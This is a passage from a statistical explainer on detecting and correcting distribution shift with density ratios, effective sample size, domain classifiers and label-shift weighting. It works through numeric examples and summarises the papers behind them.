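The weight grows exponentially with x. For δ = 1 it is 0.61 at x = 0, 1.65 at x = 1 and 12.2 at x = 3.

### Detection and correction as the shift grows

With equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, the best domain classifier assigns x to deployment when w(x) > 1, which means x > δ/2. A training input falls below δ/2 with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A deployment input falls above δ/2 with the same probability, so the best accuracy is Φ(δ/2). The AUC is the probability that a random deployment input is larger than a random training input. Their difference is normal with mean δ and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(δ/√2). The KL divergence is the deployment average of log w(x) = δx − δ²/2, and since x averages δ in deployment, it equals δ²/2.

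Correction depends on the effective sample size, which *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) defines through a ratio of variances, taking inputs drawn directly from deployment as the unweighted examples. The usual formula follows if the loss varies by the same amount, σ², at every weight. A weighted average Σwᵢℓᵢ/Σwᵢ then has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², and an ordinary average of m losses has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

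```
effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²  ≈  n / (training average of w²)
```

The approximation holds in large samples because w averages 1 over training. For the day, dusk and night photographs, the average of w² is 0.6 × 1/9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.87, so 1,000 training photographs are worth about 349. For the normal distributions, completing the square gives

```
p(x) w(x)² = exp(δ²) × (density of N(2δ, 1) at x)
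```

A density integrates to 1, so the average of w² is exp(δ²), and 1,000 training examples are worth about 1,000 × exp(−δ²).

| δ | Best accuracy | AUC | Standard deviations above chance, 1,000 held-out inputs | KL (nats) | Average of w² | Effective size of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 0.005 | 1.01 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 6.2 | 0.125 | 1.28 | 779 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 12 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 368 |
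| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 22 | 2 | 54.6 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 27 | 4.5 | 8,103 | 0.1 |

With 1,000 held-out inputs, a test at the 5% level detects a shift of about δ = 0.26 with 95% probability. Smaller shifts may go unnoticed, but reweighting for them would change little. If the developer wants at least 100 effective examples, enough to measure an error rate of 20% with a standard error of 4 percentage points, then exp(−δ²) must be at least 0.1, which means δ ≤ 1.52. So with samples of this size, a shift is both detectable and correctable when δ is between about 0.26 and 1.5, which corresponds to a best AUC between about 0.57 and 0.86.

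More data extends this range much further at the lower end than at the upper. Increasing the number of held-out inputs from a thousand to a million makes the smallest detectable shift 32 times smaller. The same increase in training examples only doubles the largest correctable shift, to √ln(10,000) = 3.03.

The formula for effective size ignores where the model makes its errors. Take δ = 1 and two models, one wrong whenever x < 0 and the other wrong whenever x > 2. Both have a deployment error of 15.9%, and for 1,000 training examples the formula gives an effective size of 368 for both. But if we calculate the variance of each weighted error directly, without dividing by the total weight, the 1,000 training examples are as informative as about 3,640 deployment examples for the first model and 100 for the second. The first model errs where training inputs are plentiful, so the training data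 measure its error more precisely than a deployment sample of the same size would. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticise the formula partly because it ignores where the errors fall. The formula also never gives a value above n, although the true effective size can exceed n, as it does for the first model.

### Many small shifts add up

If the features are independent, an input's weight is the product of its per-feature weights, so the average of w² is also a product. With d features each shifted by δ, that average is exp(dδ²). A shift of 0.5 in one feature leaves 779 effective examples out of 1,000, but the same shift in ten features leaves 82. In 100 features it leaves exp(−25) of the sample, about 1 in 70 billion, so getting 100 effective examples would require about 7 trillion training examples. Detection is almost perfect with the same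 100 features, because their shifts combine into a distance of √100 × 0.5 = 5 standard deviations. This gives an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.64 for each feature alone.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size much less when features are correlated, because their shifts partly repeat one another. If every pair of the 100 features has a correlation of 0.5 in both distributions, the exponent falls from 25 to 0.495, and 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 610. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to overlap unless their correlations are also known.

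Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that adding features can never raise the large-sample effective size. They also trained decision trees on the shifted normals, with a million training examples and the true weights. The label depended only on the first feature, but the error on deployment data still rose as they added others, whose shifts made the weights more unequal.

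The same paper then tests simulated shifts in ten public data sets, with effective sample sizes below 1% of the actual size. Estimated weights based on a few selected features generally gave lower errors than weights based on all the features, often by large margins even when the latter were the true weights. This suggests that poor overlap did more damage than errors in estimating the ratio. The experiment was designed to favour that result, because most of the data sets had added noise features and only the simulated shifts that hurt unweighted trees most were kept.

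### Two answers to how much data is enough

The average of w² also appears in guarantees for training. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) bound how far any model's deployment error can exceed its weighted training error, for losses between 0 and 1 and models of limited complexity. The bound is proportional to the square root of the average of w² and shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8). Ignoring a logarithmic factor, a shift of δ = 2 therefore takes about 200 times as much training data as no shift to reach the same bound. They also prove a lower bound for bounded weights. If the models include one that is always wrong, and the weights vary enough relative to their maximum, then with at least some fixed probability, at least one model has a gap of at least √((average of w² − 1)/(4n)) between the two errors.

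The largest weight matters less than the average of w². Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normals whose means differ by only 0.05. Their ratio w(x) grows without limit as x increases, but the weights are huge only where both distributions almost never produce inputs, so the average of w² is just 1.0025.

A difference in spread can be much worse. For normal distributions, Cortes and colleagues show that the average of w² is finite only if the training standard deviation exceeds about 0.71 times the deployment one. In their experiment, each distribution was an equal mixture of two normals in the plane, and the decision boundary had to be a straight line. Weighted training soon succeeded when the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the deployment one, but when it was 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50% even with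 5,000 training examples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient when log w varies little over deployment inputs compared with its average. More exactly, if log w typically varies by s, exp(KL + a few s) samples are enough and exp(KL − a few s) are too few. The table compares this requirement with the average of w², which is roughly the number of training examples worth one deployment example.

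| Training and deployment | exp(KL) | Average of w² |
|---|---|---|
| Normals shifted by 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Normals shifted by 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Normals shifted by 3 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 100 independent features, each shifted by 0.5 | 270,000 | 72 billion |
| Heads in 100 coin tosses, probability 0.5 against 0.7 | 3,700 | 2.8 million |
| Normals with variance 0.5 against 1 | 1.2 | infinite |

The coin example comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis. The last row adapts an example from *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026), which points out that the average of w² can be infinite while the KL divergence is finite.

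The two columns differ because the average of w² depends heavily on inputs that almost never occur. By the identity above, half of that average comes from x > 2δ. At δ = 3, these are inputs above 6, where every weight exceeds 700,000. They have little effect on the deployment error because only one deployment input in 740 is that large. Among training inputs the fraction is one in a billion, so a sample of 1,000 almost never contains one. When a sample does contain one, its estimate is far too high, and the variance includes such samples. The KL divergence averages log w instead, which is only 13.5 where w is 700,000, so it reflects whether the training inputs reach the typical deployment inputs, around x = 3.

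For a developer with a single sample, typical accuracy matters more than the variance over all possible samples, so exp(KL) is the more relevant figure when the divergence is large. For small shifts, exp(KL) is imprecise. At δ = 3, log w has a standard deviation of 3 over deployment inputs, and moving one standard deviation either way changes the required sample size from 90 to 4.5 or 1,800, a range that includes a training set of 1,000.

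Li and colleagues describe how the weighted estimate usually fails below the threshold. It is very probably too low, because the sample does not yet contain the examples whose weights make up most of the total. If the estimate is of an error rate, the model looks better than it is. Dividing by the total weight removes the general downward bias, but as Cortes and colleagues note, one training example may then outweigh all the others combined.

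### Samples that look healthy

The developer has to compute the effective size from a sample, which can miss the points with large weights. We can see how much this matters for the two normals by placing 1,000 training points at evenly spaced quantiles of N(0, 1), roughly as they would fall in a typical sample.

| δ | True effective size | Sample formula | Share of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
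| 1 | 368 | 382 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 18 | 48 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 29% |

The sample formula overestimates the effective sample size more as the shift grows. Its result can't fall below 1, and Elvira and colleagues consider it a major defect that the formula can't show when the variance is infinite.

At δ = 3, a value of 9 out of 1,000 would still worry most developers. But a rare type of input can hide the problem. Suppose night photographs make up 1 in 100,000 training photographs and half of those seen in deployment. Each night photograph then has a true weight of 50,000, each other photograph has a weight of about 0.5, and the true effective size of 1,000 training examples is 0.04. However, 99% of training sets of that size contain no night photographs, so all 1,000 weights are equal and the formula gives an effective size of exactly 1,000.

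*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) has an example where the failure is at least visible. The task is to estimate the mean of a standard normal distribution restricted to values above 5, using draws from the whole distribution. Only about one draw in 3.5 million lies above 5, and the rest get a weight of zero. Small samples often contain no draws above 5, so their effective sample size is undefined.

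An estimate of the variance from the same sample has the same weakness. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis estimated the average of a function that always equals 1, so they knew the exact error. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small over sample sizes from 1 to a million, even where the actual error was large. They also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which this test will very probably indicate success, however far apart the two distributions are. That sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows only that the test is flawed in principle, but the coin example shows that it can also fail in practice.

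Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if that average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the table above, this rule would already reject δ = 1. It still wrongly accepts the sample size for the night photographs, because every weight there has a share of 0.1%. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample.

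The deployment sample is a better check because deployment inputs are common where the weights are large. Since w(x)p(x) = q(x), the average of w² over training equals the average of w over deployment, an identity that Maia Polo and Vicente use in their derivation. At δ = 3, 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles of the deployment distribution give an average weight of about 6,050 and an effective size of 0.17, which is close to the true 0.12. The training sample gave 9. With the night photographs, half of the deployment sample has a weight of 50,000, which makes the problem obvious. But the developer has only the estimate ŵ, and this check works only if ŵ is accurate where training inputs are scarce or absent.

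### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, show how badly a classifier can estimate the ratio in such a region. In their example one distribution is a standard normal, which we can take as training, and the other is a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10⁻⁶, which we can take as deployment. The logarithm of the true ratio is almost exactly

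```
log w(x) = 13.8 − (5 × 10¹¹) x²
```

The classifier used the correct formula with its constant fixed at 13.8, leaving only the coefficient of x² to estimate. Because the formula was correct and a grid search could find the best coefficient, neither a wrong model nor a poor optimiser could explain a failure. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the logistic fit was still far from the true coefficient.

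The two densities are equal at about |x| = 5 × 10⁻⁶. Of 10,000 training inputs, an average of 0.04 fall that close to zero, and the nearest is typically about 10⁻⁴ from zero. Nearly all the deployment inputs lie within 3 × 10⁻⁶ of zero. A wide range of coefficients therefore separates the two samples almost perfectly, with almost the same loss, so the classifier detects the shift very well but the data do not determine its odds.

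Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem. Over the sample sizes they tried, each tenfold increase in data reduced the estimation error by the same modest amount. Two other common loss functions failed in the same way.

Their rule of thumb is that classifier estimates usually work when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and are often severely inaccurate above that. Estimates can also fail below 20 nats, as in their own example, where the divergence is only ln(10⁶) − ½ = 13.3 nats. The 20-nat figure is consistent with another of their tests, which used 100,000 samples to compare normal variables correlated in pairs with independent ones. The largest divergence an estimator can handle depends on the sample size and on how well the model's form carries over to regions without data.

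Correction usually fails at much smaller divergences. With shifted normals, a divergence of 2 nats already reduces 1,000 training examples to an effective sample size of 18, and 20 nats reduces it to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Telescoping: many small ratios instead of one large one

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to place intermediate distributions, which they call waymarks, between deployment and training. With three waymarks m₁, m₂ and m₃,

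```
q(x)     q(x)     m₁(x)     m₂(x)     m₃(x)
────  =  ─────  × ─────  ×  ─────  ×  ─────
p(x)     m₁(x)    m₂(x)     m₃(x)     p(x)
```

The waymark densities cancel, so nobody needs to know their formulas. The method needs only samples from them, and works as follows.

1. Pair each deployment input at random with a training input.
2. Mix each pair in increasing proportions, as √(1 − α²) × (deployment input) + α × (training input), with α rising from 0 to 1. Each value of α gives one waymark sample. For discrete data, replace a growing block of the features instead.
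3. Train a classifier on each pair of neighbouring samples. The classifiers can share most of a neural network and have separate output layers.
4. Add the estimated log-ratios to get log ŵ(x).
5. If a classifier's loss falls close to zero, its two samples are still too far apart, so change the spacing or add waymarks.

Suppose the waymarks' standard deviations in the narrow-normal example rise from 10⁻⁶ to 1 by a factor of 32 at each step. Each neighbouring pair is then about 3 nats apart. Out of 10,000 inputs from the wider distribution in a pair, about 660 fall where the narrower one has the higher density, compared with 0.04 before. This gives each classifier enough ambiguous inputs to determine its coefficient.

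In Rhodes and colleagues' experiment, telescoping gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier did from 100,000. With the correlated pairs, telescoping stayed accurate up to 80 nats in 320 dimensions. On images of handwritten digits, varying the number of waymarks from 5 to 30 made little difference.

The narrow and wide normals share a centre, so testing telescoping on them did not expose one of its weaknesses. Each classifier learns from two neighbouring samples, but the final ratio depends on all of them being accurate at the same input. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and did not find it a problem in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that it was a problem for two narrow normals centred at −1 and 1, with three waymarks between them. Each classifier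 was accurate on its own training samples but not on inputs from the two original distributions, which most of the classifiers were not trained on. In effect, the estimator itself suffered from distribution shift, and multiplying the ratios combined the classifiers' errors.

Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier on all the samples at once, with a class for deployment, a class for training and one for each auxiliary distribution. The classifier computes a score h for each class, and with equal class sizes its probability for a class is exp(h) divided by the sum of exp(h) over all classes. At the optimum, these probabilities match the true ones from Bayes' rule. Dividing the deployment probability by the training probability cancels the common denominator, which leaves

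```
log w(x) = h_deployment(x) − h_training(x)
```

This holds wherever any of the classes has data, because the same classifier was trained on all of them. The auxiliary distributions should overlap with both originals. For the two narrow normals, a single broad Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) gave a much better estimate than the two-class classifier.

Kimura and Bondell (2024), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds*, keep the chain but change the path it follows between the two distributions. To sample from a point on the path, their method reweights inputs from one end of the path using the current estimate of the ratio, then alternates between updating the ratio and the samples. It outperformed straight mixtures in their experiments. The number of steps again mattered little. Going from 10 steps to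 100 lowered the average error by under 4%, less than the variation between trials.

### A better ratio supplies no missing data

In the narrow-normal example, the average of the true w² over the training distribution is about 707,000, so even with the exact ratio, 10,000 training examples have an effective size of 0.014. Telescoping can recover the ratio, but it doesn't change this effective size, which depends only on the two distributions and the size of the training set.

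The ratio of the shifted normals depends only on δ. The difference between the sample means estimates δ with a standard error of 0.045 from 1,000 inputs of each kind, however large the shift is. A developer who knows the form of the distributions can therefore estimate the ratio well at δ = 5, but the effective size of the 1,000 training examples is still about 10⁻⁸.

The waymark samples can't fill the gap either, because they have no labels. Averaging the pixels of a day photograph and a night photograph gives an input that helps train a domain classifier, but nobody knows what the model should predict for it, and it may not resemble any input the model will receive.

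A more accurate ratio makes the check on the deployment sample more reliable, so the developer can find out sooner that reweighting will fail and collect labels instead. At δ = 3, according to the variance formula, the developer would need about 810,000 reweighted training examples to match the precision of 100 labelled deployment inputs.

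## Detecting shifts in image data with classifiers

The density of photographs has no known formula, unlike that of a normal distribution. A developer who suspects that incoming images have changed must therefore estimate the density ratio, or a quantity that depends on it, from samples of the old and new images and check whether chance could explain the result.

### Three tests built on an estimated ratio

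The simplest test, introduced earlier, compares a domain classifier's held-out accuracy with guessing. If p = q and the two samples are the same size, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* gives the approximate power of this binomial test, the probability that it detects a real difference. For a classifier with true accuracy ½ + ε and n held-out inputs, at the 5% level,

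```
power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )
```

A classifier that is right 55% of the time detects the shift with probability 0.26 from 100 held-out inputs and 0.94 from 1,000. A more flexible classifier may be more accurate, but it needs more data to fit, which leaves less for testing. The samples should also be equal in size, because with 9,900 training images and 100 deployment images, a classifier that labels every image "training" is right 99% of the time.

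Accuracy counts every right answer equally, however informative the input. Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, use the classifier's log-odds instead:

```
T = (mean log-odds of held-out deployment inputs) − (mean log-odds of held-out training inputs)
```

If the classifier has learned the true ratio, T estimates the KL divergence from q to p plus the divergence from p to q. For the day, dusk and night photographs, the sum is 0.585 + 0.498 = 1.08 nats. To find how large T gets by chance, a permutation test shuffles the labels "training" and "deployment" among the held-out inputs a few hundred times, recomputing T after each shuffle. It rejects p = q if the real T exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. The classifier has already scored every input, so the test requires no refitting. Calibration matters little here, because an overconfident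 classifier that doubles all the log-odds doubles both the real T and every shuffled T.

The log-odds help most when the difference between the samples is confined to a small region. In one of Cheng and Cloninger's examples, one sample is standard normal, and the other is 92% standard normal and 8% a narrow bump around 3. The true log-odds are large near the bump and close to zero for most other inputs, but the accuracy test gives those other inputs full weight, which adds noise. Cheng and Cloninger's calculation of signal and noise implies that, for the same power, the accuracy test needs roughly 9% more held-out data than the log-odds test, and a standard kernel test needs about 70% more. When only the mean differed, the tests performed about equally on the same held-out data, and kernel tests that used all the data did better.

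Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Least-squares two-sample test*, do without a classifier. Their test fits ŵ by least squares and uses it to estimate the Pearson divergence:

```
PE = ½ Σ p(x) (w(x) − 1)² = ½ × (deployment average of w) − ½
```

The divergence is zero when p = q and 0.93 for the photographs. It also determines the effective sample size after correction, which is n/(1 + 2PE). *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) describes a permutation test in which each permutation pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into the original sizes and re-estimates the divergence. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the one between the original samples.

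The result depends on whether the test estimates q/p or p/q. Sugiyama and colleagues suggest running both versions and taking the smaller p-value, which detects more real shifts but raises somewhat more false alarms. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* replaces w with q/(αq + (1 − α)p), which never exceeds 1/α and is easier to estimate. In its simulations, α = 0.5 worked reasonably well throughout, while α = 0.95 flattened the ratio so much that real shifts became hard to detect. The bounded ratio is useful for detection, but weights from it do not reproduce the deployment average.

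The two classifier tests need separate data for fitting and testing because a flexible classifier can memorise the data it was fitted on. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each image the label of the closest stored image. Each stored image is closest to itself, so the classifier labels all of them correctly, even when p = q. Shuffling these labels without refitting the classifier would not help, because its scores would still match the real labels better than the shuffled ones. The least-squares test can use all the data for both fitting and testing because it refits ŵ on every shuffle, so overfitting raises the real and shuffled divergences alike. A thousand shuffles require a thousand fits, which is practical for a one-line solution but not for a deep network.

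### Ten simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting shift on two standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles at 32 × 32 pixels. They altered only the images that stood in for deployment, in ten ways:

- random noise at three strengths;
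- random rotation, displacement and zoom, also at three strengths;
- adversarial changes, which are small changes to the pixels computed to mislead a classifier;
- removal of some images of one class;
- medium rotation, displacement and zoom combined with such a removal;
- a sample with images of only one class, some of them rotated, displaced and zoomed.

The shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The deployment sample ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and each test was run at the 5% significance level on five random splits of the data.

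One of the methods was a domain classifier with the binomial test. Another passed both samples through the label classifier, the network that already predicts which digit or object an image shows, and compared the output probabilities. For each of the ten classes, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measured the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions of the predicted probability. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, the method reported a shift only if at least one p-value was below 0.05/10 = 0.005 (the Bonferroni correction).

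| Share of shifts detected | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier, binomial test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Label classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Label classifier's predicted classes only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network, kernel test | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

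The domain classifier has to learn from half of the deployment sample, which leaves only the other half for testing. With 10 deployment images and 10 training images, only 10 images in total remain for the test, and the classifier must get at least 9 right to reach the 5% level. The label classifier has already learned useful features from tens of thousands of labelled images, so the whole deployment sample can be used for the test. Its probabilities also contain more information than its predicted classes. For example, blurred digits may lower the network's confidence from 0.99 to 0.7 without changing the predicted class.

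These rates are averages over a mix of shifts that the experimenters chose, and detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, the test on the label classifier's probabilities always detected strong noise, but it detected weak noise in only 10% of runs and the removal of images from one class in 70%. When every deployment image came from one class, 20 images were enough to detect the shift. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the average rates.

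### Judging harm from the most confident images

Rabanser and colleagues also used the domain classifier to judge whether a shift is harmful. Its predictions rank the deployment images by how unlike the training images they are, which is the same as ranking them by ŵ. A person labels the top-ranked images, and the developer checks the model's accuracy on them. If it is much lower than on images from the training distribution, the shift is probably harmful. The number of labels needed was between 0.1% and 1% of the sample size.

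For the medium rotations, displacements and zooms on MNIST, the model's accuracy on these images and its true accuracy on the deployment sample both fell well below its usual level. For COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, the training images showed each object from angles between 0° and 175° and the deployment images from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not fall, so it did not need reweighting. Reweighting could have done little anyway, because the two samples had no viewing angle in common.

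Accuracy on the top-ranked images is not an estimate of deployment accuracy. In the example of day, dusk and night photographs, the domain classifier would select night photographs. The model's error is 40% on those but 24% over all deployment photographs. The check can also miss harm in images that the classifier ranks lower.

The tests also detected a shift between the original MNIST training and test sets, which most users assume were split at random. Many of the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A separate comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The harm check showed no effect on the model's accuracy.

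### What later work changed

Later work confirmed part of these results and showed the limits of others. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced the detection rates of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and kernel tests with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points. They then injected artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. A fast approximation of the kernel test detected 80% of the stronger drift with 3% false alarms. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each column raised an alarm every time, with or without drift, because some columns behaved like identifiers and their values differed between the samples. When the drift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, even the better tests could not reliably detect it.

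The label classifier's advantage depended on the kind of shift. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Tests on the label classifier's outputs were best at detecting changes in how common a disease was, but they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among the X-ray patients. With 250 mammogram exams, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features from trained image networks detected at least 80%.

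A network trained to recognise pneumonia learns to ignore what is irrelevant to pneumonia, so its outputs may hardly change when the scanner does. The best features for detecting shifts came from networks trained without labels, which retain more of the image. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore test both the outputs and these features, and apply the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values together. They leave out domain classifiers because they would have to train a new one for each new deployment sample, which takes a lot of computation in continuous monitoring.

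Implementations of the same test may also differ in accuracy and speed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore sets up a comparison of several monitoring libraries on satellite and aerial images. It distinguishes tests on a whole window of images from scores for single images.

A domain classifier can supply such single-input scores too. *Beyond the training set* (Damani, Brookes and colleagues, 2023) used one in protein design, where an algorithm searches for sequences for which a model predicts high values. The search drifts away from the model's training data. In a laboratory experiment on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, the model's error rose sharply as the search went on, and most late designs failed basic functional requirements, although the model had been accurate on held-out sequences similar to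 its training data. The domain classifier's log-odds identified the shift, so designers could set a limit on the log-odds and choose only sequences below it. This restricts the model to regions where it has data instead of trying to correct its predictions elsewhere.

### Correcting label shift with the same classifier

The idea of testing the label classifier's outputs comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, who also used those outputs for correction. They assume label shift, so the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate within each class as before. Write ŷ for its prediction and w(y) = q(y)/p(y) for the weight of label y. Then

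```
q(ŷ) = Σ q(ŷ|y) q(y)
     = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)          since inputs within each label are unchanged
     = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y)         since q(y) = w(y) p(y)
```

The developer can estimate p(ŷ, y) from held-out labelled training data and q(ŷ) by counting predictions in deployment. The only unknowns are the weights. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives these shares of the training distribution:

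| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Predicted negative | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In deployment, the classifier predicts positive for 34% of inputs instead of 55%. With 100 deployment inputs, that drop is already about four standard deviations, so the shift is easy to detect. The weights a for positives and b for negatives solve

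```
0.45a + 0.10b = 0.34
0.05a + 0.40b = 0.66        →   a = 0.4,  b = 1.6
```

Positives therefore make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of deployment inputs, less than the 34% predicted positive, because many of the positive predictions are false. In matrix form, w = C⁻¹μ, where C is the table of joint shares, called the confusion matrix, and μ lists the deployment prediction rates. The developer then retrains the classifier, weighting each example by the entry of w for its label.

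The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as C is invertible. C has no inverse if the classifier gives the same mix of predictions for both classes, and the weights are unstable if it barely tells them apart. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the positive-prediction rate changes the estimated share of positives by 1.4 points. If the classifier were right only 60% of the time in each class, the same error would change it by 5 points. Lipton and colleagues' error bound also grows as the smallest singular value of C shrinks. If that value is below a chosen limit, their algorithm leaves all weights at 1.

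The equations can also give a negative weight, which would reward the model for mistakes, so the algorithm sets it to zero. A negative weight may mean that the shift isn't label shift. The classifier in the example predicts positive for 20% of true negatives, so under label shift its expected positive-prediction rate can't fall below 20%. A rate of 15% among 1,000 deployment inputs would be about four standard deviations below that minimum, which is strong evidence against label shift.

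Overlap is a much smaller problem for label weights than for input weights. Every class in deployment must also occur in training, but the images don't have to be matched any further. If a class makes up a share p(y) of the training data, its weight can't exceed 1/p(y). Under any label shift, 1,000 training examples have an effective sample size of at least 500 with two equally common classes, and at least 100 with ten. Lipton and colleagues recommend building training sets with equal class frequencies when the future frequencies are unknown.

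In experiments, the method estimated the weights on MNIST more accurately than a label-shift version of kernel mean matching, which the researchers could run on at most about 8,000 examples. Weighted training also improved predictions on CIFAR-10. The researchers created the shifts by changing only the class frequencies, so the label-shift assumption was guaranteed to hold.

*Learning under Target Shift* extends the method to continuous outcomes such as prices or blood pressure. The weight becomes a function w(y), and its average over the outcomes likely at x gives the ratio for that input:

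```
q(x)/p(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y|x) dy
```

Recovering w(y) requires undoing this averaging, which magnifies small errors in the data. The method therefore represents w(y) with kernels and adds a penalty that keeps the solution smooth. Under the method's assumptions, the estimate converges at the best possible rate, n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where ι measures how smooth w(y) is. For ι = 1, halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data. If the samples used to estimate w(y) are large enough, the final weighted regression converges as fast as ordinary kernel regression without shift.

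### The same data, two corrections

The drop from 55% to 34% positive predictions also fits covariate shift, like the word count in the spam example. If the developer sees only the classifier's predictions, the weights under covariate shift depend on the prediction: 0.34/0.55 = 0.62 for predicted positives and 0.66/0.45 = 1.47 for predicted negatives. The deployment error is then 0.10 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 1.47 = 0.135, compared with 0.10 × 1.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.18 under label shift.

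| | Training | Deployment under label shift | Deployment under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| Truly positive | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Predicted positives that are truly positive | 82% | 53% | 82% |
| Error | 15% | 18% | 13.5% |

The error has risen under one account and fallen under the other, although both fit the same labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, even with complete knowledge of the training distribution and q(x), one cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy without further assumptions that fix how labels depend on inputs in deployment. A larger sample or a more powerful test therefore does not remove the ambiguity.

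The result also applies to Garg and colleagues' own method, which uses no density ratio, so there must be shifts on which it fails. The method finds a confidence threshold such that the share of held-out training inputs below it equals the model's error on them, and predicts the deployment error from the share of deployment inputs below the same threshold. Across many image and text data sets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

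Researchers disagree about what to do when the type of shift is unknown. Lipton and colleagues consider their correction one of the first things to try, even where the label shift assumption may not hold. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that applying it to a covariate shift can severely damage calibration and clinical performance. In the example, a developer who wrongly assumed label shift would believe that 20% of patients were positive when 35% were.

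Knowing how the data arise can help identify the kind of shift. Lipton and colleagues, following Schölkopf and colleagues, associate label shift with predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) applies this reasoning to scans and distinguishes five kinds of shift. Disease may become more common, the patient population may change, the disease may look different, a new scanner may alter the images, or annotators may follow a new policy. Several of these can happen at once when a model moves to another hospital.

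The images can sometimes rule out label shift. After detecting a shift, Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new class frequencies, resample the reference images to match them and repeat the feature test. If the difference disappears, they attribute the shift to class frequencies alone. If it remains, the images have changed in some other way, and a further test on the label classifier's outputs indicates whether the frequencies changed too. The procedure distinguished the three cases accurately on simulated shifts in all three kinds of medical image. However, its estimate of the class frequencies assumes label shift, and a new scanner can change the classifier's outputs much as a rise in disease prevalence would. A remaining difference also doesn't establish covariate shift, because the disease's appearance may have changed.

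Labeling a few deployment examples gives more direct evidence. If the developer in the two-class example checks 30 predicted positives, about 16 should be truly positive under label shift and about 25 under covariate shift. These counts differ by more than three standard deviations under either kind of shift.

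## Uber's user-targeting models: one domain classifier, three corrections

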